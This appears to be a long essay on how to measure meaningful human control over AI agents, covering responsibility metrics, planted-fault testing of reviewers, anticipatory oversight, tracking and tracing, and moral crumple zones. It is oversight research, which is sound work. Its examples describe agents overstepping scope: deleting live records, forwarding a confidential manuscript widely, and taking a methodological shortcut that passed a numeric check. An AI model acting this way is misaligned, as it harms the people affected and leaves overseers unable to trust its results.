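Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's unique share in determining outcomes. They call this share causal responsibility, which is different from legal or moral blame. Their measure uses entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits:

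*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. The human's share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*<sub>1</sub> … *Y*<sub>m</sub>, *Y*<sub>a</sub>, *Y*<sub>s</sub>) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Z* is the action that is finally carried out. The *Y* terms stand for everything the automation contributed: its measurements, its analysis and the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when all of this is known, and the model attributes that remainder to the human. For an aid that gives only a yes-or-no recommendation *Y*, and a human whose decision *X* settles the outcome, the formula reduces to

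Resp(*X*) = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*).

If an operator always follows the aid, its recommendation reveals her decision, so no uncertainty remains and her share is 0. If she always ignores it, its recommendation reveals nothing about her decision, so the numerator equals the denominator and her share is 1.

For a case in between, suppose the monitor flags half of all commands and the developer follows it nine times in ten, whether or not it has flagged the command. *H*(*X*) is 1 bit and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is about 0.47, so her share is 47%. Her share is the same whether she corrects the monitor's mistakes or adds new ones when she departs from it. An operator who ignores the monitor and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. **A large causal share therefore doesn't mean good control.** The formula gives no answer for a developer who approves everything, because both entropies are then 0.

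Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found a real case of a large share with poor results. Sixty students played factory inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. An aid gave its own verdict by showing a red or green square. The researchers set each student's unaided *d′* at either 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Every student worked with both a weak aid (*d′* = 1) and an accurate one (*d′* = 2.3).

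Students with a *d′* of 1 should have left most of the work to the accurate aid. Their best share under the model was 12%, but they took 46%. Their combined *d′* was 2.0, lower than if they had always followed the aid. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the most demanding form of effective oversight, in which a person and an AI together outperform either alone. These students did not achieve synergy, yet a high responsibility score would have made their involvement look meaningful.

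The model's predictions are still a useful warning for anyone who relies on a human in the loop. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, when an aid's *d′* is more than twice the person's, a rational person contributes less than 20%, even if she formally makes every decision. Her calculated share is the same whether she is in the loop or on the loop, because the same information reaches the decision in both cases. But Douer and Meyer leave out timing and assume that people's performance stays constant, so the calculations don't cover fatigue or a veto that comes too late, two of the main worries about supervising agents.

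A larger human share can also be right even when the aid is more accurate. If the aid's designers weigh misses and false alarms very differently from the user, the user has good reason to overrule it more often. In one such case, a weak inspector's best share in the model rises from 12% to 73%.

Investigators of a single accident can't calculate the share, because entropy describes a distribution over many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose a separate measure of how reasonable the person's choice was, given what they knew at the time. A developer who approved a deletion based on credible but false information would score well on this measure despite the result.

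### Planting faults

Airports have long planted faults in baggage screeners' daily work, because real bombs are too rare for screeners to be judged by how many they find. Many airports use software that projects pre-recorded images of weapons and explosives onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require this, and airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats.

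A company could do the same with an agent by mixing fake deletion requests with real ones, as long as approving a fake has no effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends tracking how often reviewers catch planted faults over time. It also suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong, which requires no planted faults. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, but one whose override rate matches the error rate may still be overriding the wrong decisions.

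Researchers have begun to run this kind of test on people who approve agents' actions. Anthropic did so in a study with 1,053 testers. The leading AI companies are among the places where such tests matter most, because AI monitors there check the work of agents that do AI research and pass possible problems to human reviewers. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of those reviewers.

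Planted faults may not resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artifacts or implausible combinations of threat and bag. A screener could learn to recognise the artifacts instead of the bombs. With software agents, a fake request to delete the customer table may be easier to spot than a real mistake reached through twenty sensible steps. Copying faults from the agent's past runs would help, but only with kinds of failure that have already happened.

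Planted faults are also usually much more common than real ones, which can change the overseer's threshold. In signal detection theory, as Douer and Meyer set it out, the best threshold depends on the share of faulty actions, *p*, as well as on costs. It pays to reject an action when the overseer's impression of it is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty action as from a sound one, where

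β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose one action in five is faulty in a test, and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Then β is 1, and an overseer with a *d′* of 2 does best with a *c* of 0, catching 84% of faults. If only one action in a thousand is faulty at work and a miss is still four times as bad, β is about 250. At her best threshold, she then lets nearly everything through and catches about 4% of faults. Real people probably don't adjust this completely, and a miss that destroys a customer database is far worse than four false alarms. Still, a catch rate from a test with many faults could be badly misleading about work where faults are rare.

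The best reply is to keep planting faults during ordinary work, without warning, so that the overseer works under the conditions of the test. Airports do this partly to improve detection, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends it to keep reviewers vigilant. Results arrive slowly, though. If a developer handles 100 requests a day and one in 200 contains a planted fault, she will see 20 planted faults in 40 working days. Even if she catches all 20, her employer can be 95% confident only that her true catch rate is above 86%.

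Severe failures are so rare that companies can hardly ever check whether reviewers who catch planted errors also catch them. Companies can more easily check this for lesser faults, by auditing a random sample of approved actions and comparing the real errors each reviewer missed with that reviewer's score on planted errors.

Cost is another obstacle to empirical tests. Langer and colleagues note that the tests need people trained in research methods, and that results from one workplace may not carry over to another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the tests, for example after a system update or a change of staff. The researchers suggest using a checklist and adding an empirical test where it leaves doubt.

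### Finding the cause of a bad score

If the shop's developer stops only half of the planted deletions, her employer knows that something is wrong but not what to fix. Calculating *d′* and *c* narrows down the cause by distinguishing poor discrimination from a badly placed threshold. But a low *d′* can have several causes, and neither number shows whether she could have stopped a deletion she had recognised as dangerous.

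The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a way to search for the cause. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task with three preconditions, and add two for intervention. Applied to the developer, they become five questions:

- **Information availability:** Does the permission prompt show that the command will reach the live database?
- **Information detection:** Does she notice the database's name, or is it buried in forty lines of text?
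- **Information interpretation:** Does she realise that "customers-main" is the live database and not a copy?
- **Oversight capability:** Does she have the authority, skill and willingness to stop the agent?
- **Intervention feasibility:** Can she still stop it in time, at an acceptable cost?

A tester can investigate these by changing one condition at a time. He could move the database's name to the top of the prompt and measure the catch rate again. He could also ask the developer to point out dangerous commands without having to stop them. If she points out 90% but stops only 50%, the problem is in intervening. Chen and colleagues' experiment made this kind of change by adding restaurant labels. The overseers already had the reviews, so the drop in false alarms showed that part of their difficulty was matching each review to a restaurant.

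Supporters of separate scores can reply that these five preconditions are themselves parts of oversight. That is largely true, and the first three overlap heavily with operator understanding. But someone who tests results uses scores for the preconditions only to explain a bad catch rate.

This can still go wrong when two preconditions fail at once. If the prompt is unclear and the stop button takes a minute to work when the deletion takes a second, clarifying the prompt won't raise the catch rate. The tester might then conclude that the original prompt was fine, and learn otherwise only after somebody fixed the button. Checking each precondition directly would have revealed both faults from the start.

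## The view that control comes from limits set before the agent acts

A catch rate only makes sense if harm comes from particular faulty actions that an overseer could stop. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent can also do harm through a long series of actions that each look fine. They argue that people can't prevent this just by reacting to what the agent does. If people review every action, the agent loses the autonomy that made it worth using, but if they review only overall patterns, they learn of some harms after they have happened.

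They propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the conditions under which the agent will act, inspects what it did, and revises the conditions for the next run. These conditions include when the agent must hand a decision back, so people still intervene during the run, but on terms they set earlier.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, also warns that establishing oversight can be costly and undermine an agent's main selling point, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work.

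The dilemma leaves out the compromise of reviewing only risky actions. The online shop's developer could review deletions and ignore file searches. Baum and colleagues can accept this, because somebody still has to decide beforehand which actions need approval. But then their argument shows only that advance rules are necessary, not that approval during the run is worth little.

### An agent that handles a research leader's correspondence

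The main example is an agent that manages correspondence for the leader of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators.

Over a week the agent declines many meetings, always for a sensible reason, such as a slot already being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so their requests conflict with earlier commitments to journalists and collaborators. As a result, the agent mostly turns down students, which the leader would never have wanted. In another case, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people. Each has a reason to see it, but the confidential work circulates far more widely than she would allow. If she had reviewed these actions one at a time,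 she might well have approved them all.

Baum and colleagues want her to write a "normative agenda", which typically contains:

- purposes, including which one takes priority when two conflict
- authorisation boundaries, which state what actions, tools, data and contacts are off limits
- considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her commitment to mentoring
- escalation triggers, which tell the agent to defer to a person when the stakes are high, the case is new or a pattern starts to drift

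Of these, the authorisation boundaries come closest to operational limits. The considerations are looser because practical rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues therefore reject a closed list of rules.

They expect the leader to start from the many defaults her roles supply. For example, her university's confidentiality policy applies to her whether or not she writes it down. But roles can conflict. If a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, the agenda has to settle which comes first.

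The agenda also needs mechanisms to make it effective. Training can make the agent respond to it, checks inside the agent can block certain tools, and outside barriers such as sandboxes and monitors can stop the agent or call in a person.

### Sheridan's five functions

The idea of concentrating supervision before and after a run draws on older research into automation. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe a five-step cycle that people follow when supervising computer-controlled systems such as power plants and aircraft. Baum and colleagues divide the five steps among three phases.

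| Function | What the supervisor does | With the correspondence agent | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the automation should do | Decides which requests the agent may decline | Specification |
| Teach | Turns the plan into instructions | Writes the agenda and configures the agent | Specification |
| Monitor | Watches the operation and makes small adjustments | Reads messages as they go out | Action |
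| Intervene | Breaks in to stop a task or handle an emergency | Takes over when an escalation trigger fires | Action |
| Learn | Uses the experience to plan better | Reviews the week's refusals and adds a rule about students | Inspection |

The exact number of functions isn't important. A text from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, lists six because it separates diagnosing problems from intervening.

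Baum and colleagues consider monitoring the weak point of oversight, because people's attention drifts and watching an agent closely defeats the purpose of delegating. They therefore shift most of the work to planning, teaching and learning. The leader still intervenes, but she relies on a trigger to alert her instead of watching for problems herself.

Developers who use coding agents already work somewhat like this. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers and had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. Teaching the agent what to do was largely no longer a separate step from planning, because a plan in plain language also served as the agent's instructions. Some developers did something else while the agent ran, then reviewed the finished work as a separate stage. The researchers also found 1,114 passages about supervision in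 a sample of 30 online discussion threads. Of these, 366 concerned review, 204 planning, and only 73 monitoring.

These counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Park and colleagues also showed the 19 participants Sheridan's framework before the participants drew their diagrams. Still, the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the shift. One developer found that once an agent had gone off course, redirecting it didn't help, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

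Planning also has limits. A participant in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent" and that the gaps became visible only at review. Baum and colleagues expect such gaps, and in their view improvement comes from inspection. The leader may discover how much she cares about mentoring only when she sees the week's refusals.

By then, however, the students have already lost their meetings, so inspection only prevents the harm from happening again. That is tolerable when the leader can offer new appointments, but much less so when an agent has deleted a database. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas in simulated or sandboxed runs, which would expose some of these gaps before they cause harm.

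### Four kinds of failure

When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues ask where in the cycle the failure arose, because this helps show what to repair and who is accountable.

In a specification failure, the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable. The leader never wrote that students' requests deserve special weight, and she is accountable for that omission because her role as their supervisor gave her reason to include it.

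A translation failure occurs when she wrote it down but the system didn't convert it into a form the agent could use. The software might have turned her commitment to mentoring into just a rule about messages containing the word "thesis", or kept using last month's agenda after she revised it.

In a compliance failure, the agenda is adequate and the system can represent it, but the agent doesn't follow it. For example, the agent forwards a manuscript to someone on the list of forbidden recipients. Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable for both translation and compliance failures, since both depend on the system's design.

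An inspection failure occurs when nobody really compares the agent's behaviour with the agenda. The leader is responsible if she skips her weekly review, but the system's design is at fault if it produces a million justifications, too many for anyone to read.

Translation and compliance failures may be hard to tell apart. When a language model does not follow a written instruction, an investigator may not be able to establish whether the model misinterpreted the instruction or interpreted it correctly and failed to act on it. The distinction matters more for fixing the failure than for accountability, because the provider is accountable either way.

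The case for holding the vendor responsible for all such failures is weaker when the customer controls part of the system. In the online shop, the developer's company may have configured the sandbox and issued the database password. If the agent then breaks a rule that the sandbox should have enforced, the company seems at least as responsible as the vendor.

### What there would be to measure

On this view, measuring the quality of the instructions, the limits and the inspection afterwards matters more than measuring how closely the operator watches the run. A tester at the online shop would check whether the developer had named the right database, ruled out dangerous commands and stated when the agent should ask for help.

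One method is to grade the instructions as a document. Zietsman (2026), in *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, did this for 34 instruction files written for coding agents in software projects. A file could earn up to one point for each of five features: a definition of success, criteria for judging the output, limits on scope, rules for handling different kinds of data, and a final check.

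Three AI models graded every file, and their average totals were 2.24, 2.51 and 3.68 out of 5. Under Zietsman's thresholds, the first two averages count as incomplete and the third as functional. Zietsman discloses having written the highest-scoring file. The study didn't test whether agents behave better with high-scoring files, so its scores are a poor basis for judging control.

Changing the instructions and observing the agent is more informative. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of vague instructions for managing software systems, found that failing to name the target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing or did too much. Vagueness about the aim did less damage when there was only one possible target. *AM-Bench* (2026), another benchmark, found that unclear constraints made agents less compliant and that the agents seldom asked for clarification. For the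 shop, these results suggest that the developer should take more care over naming the database than over describing the bug.

But the quality of an instruction depends partly on the system that receives it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the same model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs with its maker's own harness and in 10.5% with another. The same vague instruction is riskier in the second harness. An instruction's score can also go out of date. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a proposal for written delegation policies, notes that an agent isn't stable if its model, tools or prompts change while the specification stays the same.

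Baum and colleagues require the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes, which suggests a test for translation and compliance failures. A tester could give the agent the same hundred messages under two agendas, one favouring students and the other journalists. If the refusals hardly differ, the agenda isn't controlling the agent, however well the leader wrote it.

Escalation triggers have catch rates and false-alarm rates, just as overseers do. Suppose 20 students ask for meetings each week, and a trigger alerts the leader if the agent declines at least 8 of them. If the agent declines each request independently with a probability of 20%, which the leader considers acceptable, the trigger fires by chance in about 3% of weeks. If the probability rises to 60%, it fires in about 98% of weeks. With only five requests a week and the same 40% threshold, which is two requests, the false-alarm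 rate is about 26%. Small groups are therefore harder to protect with such triggers. The leader also has to think of students as a group at risk before she can write the trigger.

The operator's attention still matters, because the triggers are meant to send her the difficult cases. When one arrives, she may have been doing something else for hours, much like the Patriot crews who failed to regain their understanding in time. A tester would also need to measure how well she handles the cases that reach her.

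### The illusion of control

An agenda, an inspection schedule and a record of revisions can look like control even if nobody uses them. Baum and colleagues accept that the practice could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn about arrangements that make people responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent.

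Baum and colleagues reply that their approach makes the illusion easier to recognise but can't rule it out. A real agenda includes reasons that people can examine, while a token one is a flat list. Real inspection means comparing long stretches of behaviour with the agenda, not just filing records. The leader must also answer for harm even if her paperwork is perfect.

The first two points help only if someone competent checks, and a language model can write a well-reasoned agenda in seconds. A tougher test would be to plant a fault, such as a run of refusals to students, in a copy of the log and see whether the leader notices and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question how well inspection works with large volumes of activity and when reviewers lose vigilance.

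### Answering for bad luck

Suppose the leader writes a sensible agenda and inspects the agent's work carefully, but a confidential draft still leaks through an interaction nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer for the leak. This may seem unfair, since another leader with the same agenda might never face such a leak.

Baum and colleagues reply that having to answer for an outcome is different from being to blame for it. The leader owes an explanation to the people whose work leaked. She can justify herself by showing that the agenda was adequate, or excuse herself by showing that she couldn't reasonably have known about a gap in it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. They call this duty to explain strict moral answerability, by analogy with legal offences that require no intention or negligence. She owes an answer regardless of luck, though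 luck can affect how good her answer is.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's response that an earlier opportunity is enough. The leader could have taken precautions against leaks in general, even if she couldn't foresee this one. The response works well for familiar types of harm. It is less persuasive if the type of harm was unforeseeable, because it is unclear what precaution she had a chance to take.

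She may also have had limited freedom to write the agenda. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's data policy or a funder's confidentiality clause can determine parts of it, and that her institution has to give her time for inspection. Their account of responsibility covers only a single person supervising one or more agents, not cases in which several people share the task or the supervisor is an institution.

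Baum and colleagues also hold that an agent should be used only if it can represent the leader's reasons, let her check its behaviour against them, and adopt her revisions promptly and reliably. They think that current systems probably don't meet these requirements in full. They conclude that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for high-risk agents, organisations should postpone deploying such agents until they meet the requirements.

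## The view that control depends on organisations and responsibility

Baum and colleagues describe a single person supervising agents, but in the online shop several people shape what the agent can do. The vendor's engineers build it, a platform team issues the database password, a manager sets the deadline, and the developer approves the deletions. If the agent starts deleting genuine records on a Saturday night and only the platform team can revoke the password, the developer can't stop it by herself.

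On the fourth view, control depends on how an organisation distributes knowledge, authority and responsibility. An auditor who scores only the operator, the system and its limits could therefore find nothing wrong even though nobody is in control.

### Tracking and tracing

The main philosophical account behind this view is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements to decisions that run partly through a machine.

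**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. It must respond correctly both in the actual case and if the facts or reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow, and it had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

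The shop's agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it treats any two records with the same email address as duplicates. This works on the test copy, but in the live database some couples share an email address, and the agent deletes one partner's order history. The agent behaved consistently throughout, but it tracked email addresses when the developer cared about whether two records described the same person.

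Reasons can also change while the facts stay the same. If the shop's lawyers order everyone to keep records connected with a lawsuit, the agent has to stop deleting those records, even though the database has not changed.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She needn't be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver who can no longer steer is still responsible, because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive.

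An organisation can contain both kinds of understanding without any one person having both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the shop, the vendor's engineers may know that the agent can't tell a live database from a copy, but assume customers check. The developer may accept responsibility for the deletions, but assume the agent checks.

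Control in this sense doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, and the commander is to blame because the weapon did what she wanted. An arrangement could therefore score high on tracking and tracing without preventing harm.

### Whether either condition can be measured

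Tracking is the easier of the two to test. A tester could give the agent pairs of records that belong to one person and pairs that belong to a couple with a shared address, then count how often it treats them correctly. She could also change something irrelevant, such as the order of the columns, and check whether the agent's decisions stay the same. *CARE Drive* (2026) similarly tests whether the decisions of AI models for automated driving respond systematically to explicit human reasons.

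But somebody has to decide how reliable the response must be and whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that both depend on the context. Baum and colleagues note that a system can track the reasons of the people closest to it perfectly and still fail to track more distant ones. The developer wants the duplicates gone by Friday, while the finance department needs to keep old invoices, so the agent could score 100% for following the developer's instructions while breaking the finance department's rules.

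Researchers have tried to apply both conditions to partly automated cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) describes a scheme that sorts a driver's reasons into levels, from moral ones such as obeying traffic rules to operational ones such as steering. For example, the system tracks a driver's wish to change lanes smoothly if it changes lanes in a way she considers smooth. A related study applied tracking and tracing to 103 Tesla users. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the method located gaps between what drivers expected and what the car did, but it didn't yield a compliance score.

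*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) combined ratings with steering data from 24 people in a driving simulator. In every automated trial, the car headed towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash. In one mode the driver and the automation steered together, and in the other the driver took over completely by turning the wheel hard enough. Afterwards the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with several statements, including that they had sufficient control and that they felt responsible.

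The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. George and colleagues consider this evidence for their method preliminary because the participants were few and similar. The ratings also measure how much control people feel they have, but a developer can feel fully in control of an agent that is about to delete the wrong records.

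To test for tracing, an auditor could ask everyone involved what the agent can access and what they would have to answer for. The arrangement would pass if at least one person got both right. The auditor would also need records. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records can't support oversight or decisions about liability unless they show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened.

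The auditor may find that nobody understands the whole system. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) points out that harm can arise when components from different developers, maintainers and platform operators interact in proportions that nobody planned. Even perfect interviews can't settle whether it would be fair to hold the developer responsible if her manager gave her only ten minutes to review four thousand deletions.

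### A correct result from the wrong method

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), studied these problems in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. An agent can misunderstand the goal when planning, and it can depart from a good plan when carrying it out.

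In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those values across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin of error and passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

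A scientist who saw only the output would have had no reason to object. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to research. In its version, tracing requires people to understand a system's behaviour by the standards of their discipline. By that standard, nobody had control over the fly analysis until the team reviewed it.

This is a reason not to judge an agent by one correct answer, but a better test of results might also have exposed the shortcut. Suppose the flies' speeds follow a bell curve and the test allows an error of up to half a standard deviation in either direction. The speed of one randomly chosen fly would then pass about 38% of the time. If the agent had to repeat the task with three separate groups of flies, the shortcut would pass all three tests only about 6% of the time.

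Repeating an analysis is less useful for catching an error that recurs in every run. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible. To catch the mistake, someone has to know that the two languages number items differently and check that the labels line up with the flies' movements.

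Passi and Singh's fieldwork is good evidence that such failures happen, but it describes individual cases and gives no failure rates. The team's job was also to evaluate agents, so it probably examined the agents' work more closely than most users would.

### Why an individual user can't supply the components

Passi and Singh list four components of effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They argue that users can't supply these alone, and they divide the responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. The table applies their argument to the online shop.

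| Component | What the developer needs | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic understanding of the agent's abilities, limits and likely failures | The vendor has to explain them, and her employer has to train her |
| Observation | A way to see and interpret the steps behind a result | The vendor has to provide records that she can follow |
| Control | The power to restrict the agent's tools, data and actions | The vendor has to offer usable settings, and the platform team has to let her use them |
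| Intervention | The ability to pause, redirect, undo or stop the work in time | The vendor has to build these functions, and her employer has to give her time and authority |

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation, since a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders tend to emphasise intervention, and sometimes control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. One reason is that adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a clear account of what the agent has done.

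They give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Users can reduce the need for review by giving more detailed instructions, but this takes work too. The laboratory team debated how much of the scientific method to put into its prompts. An agent given too little guidance may misunderstand the task, but a user who has to spell out every step gains little by delegating it.

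These arguments show that a low score may be the fault of someone other than the user, but not that the four components are unmeasurable. If the developer can't explain why the agent chose a particular set of records, her employer might send her on a course when the problem is the vendor's unreadable log.

### Blame without the power to prevent harm

Passi and Singh worry that users will become "moral crumple zones". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term for people who are blamed for a failure although they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

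One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators wrongly concluded from another reading that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room was badly designed and managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters that set off the accident.

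In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, however, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. Investigators traced the error to its software, and the manufacturer faced lawsuits. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer.

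Elish chose a few well-known accidents and mainly studied how the press and official reports presented them. Her cases show that people can misplace blame, but not how often they do. The operators' conduct also mattered. At Three Mile Island they switched off the pumps, and Uber's safety driver may have been watching a video.

Passi and Singh see a similar risk in how companies promote agents. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT, it told users "you're always in control". If the shop's agent deletes the wrong records, the vendor could point to the developer's approval, even if the prompt didn't name the database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends matching accountability to the control people actually have.

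The shop could partly test for this mismatch by showing ten qualified colleagues the same prompt the developer approved and giving them the same twenty seconds to decide. If nine of them also approved the deletion, the main fault would probably lie with the prompt or the time limit. The responsibility share that Douer and Meyer proposed would be less useful here, because an operator who always follows the machine has a share of zero whether or not she could have overruled it.

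### Whether using agents wears away the skill to oversee them

The argument so far is that organisations often fail to give overseers what they need. Mitchell and colleagues add that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on automation get less practice at finding evidence, questioning conclusions and doing the underlying task. The developer who lets an agent write all her database commands may slowly lose the ability to spot a bad one, and a new colleague may never acquire it. This differs from a loss of vigilance, because even a rested overseer can lack the skill.

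The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it as an irony of automation in 1983. Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 illustrates it. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then stalled, and the pilots failed to perform a basic recovery. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, and accounts of the crash suggest that loss of skill was a major cause.

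For AI, the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is more indirect:

- An observational study at several medical centres reported a risk of skill loss among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. This is close to the worry about overseers, but an observational study can't easily rule out other changes that happened at the same time.
- A study of essay writing found less connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model. Brain connectivity isn't a measure of how well someone catches errors.
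- The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on shortcuts when they checked code, but they may have done so before they had agents.
- Some users have written online that they find it hard to stay engaged. These accounts can't show how common the problem is.

Going by Mitchell and colleagues' descriptions, none of these studies spent months following people who supervise agents to see whether their catch rates fell. The claim is plausible, and the colonoscopy study gives it some support, but it is unproven for AI agents. The three works on agents are not fully independent, because Samir Passi co-wrote the laboratory study, the interview study and the paper on skill loss.

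Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. A developer who reviews agents' work every day might even get better at it.

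They also describe a possible feedback loop. If AI developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, tired overseers who approve quickly could train agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. This is a hypothesis, and a company could look for the loop by checking whether approved actions also pass an independent review.

Skill loss would be hard to detect in one person. Suppose the developer's *d′* falls from 2 to 1.5 over a year while her *c* stays at 0. Her catch rate would drop from 84% to 77%, and her employer would need more than 500 planted faults in each of the two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At one planted fault every two working days, each period would last about four years. A company with fifty reviewers could pool their results and measure the average in about a month, but it wouldn't know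 which reviewers had lost skill.

### Measuring authority, training and review time

Supporters of separate scores can accept most of these criticisms and measure the organisation as well. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may stop an agent, revoke its passwords and demand that it repeat its work. The shop could test this with an unannounced drill on a Saturday night, timing how long the developer takes to cut off the agent's access. It could measure her skills by regularly giving her database tasks to do without AI, the kind of exercise Mitchell and colleagues recommend to keep skills from fading.

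Review time is also easy to measure. If agents produce twenty logs a day, each the length of Magentic-One's, reading them all takes ten hours. A developer with one hour for review can read a tenth of them. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had twenty minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 answers, less than fifteen seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

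Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for signs that review is getting worse, such as a reviewer taking less time while approving as much as before, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. But they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure. A developer who knows that quick approvals count against her can leave a prompt open without reading it, but planted faults are harder to game this way.

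Authority is harder to measure than the drill makes it seem, because someone with permission to stop an agent may still be penalised for doing so. If a colleague stopped an agent last month, missed a deadline and lost her bonus, the developer may let the next doubtful deletion through. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and choosing overseers who don't benefit from approving the work. The shop's developer fails the second condition, since she wants her bug fixed.

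## Does an operator's measured understanding predict the errors they catch?

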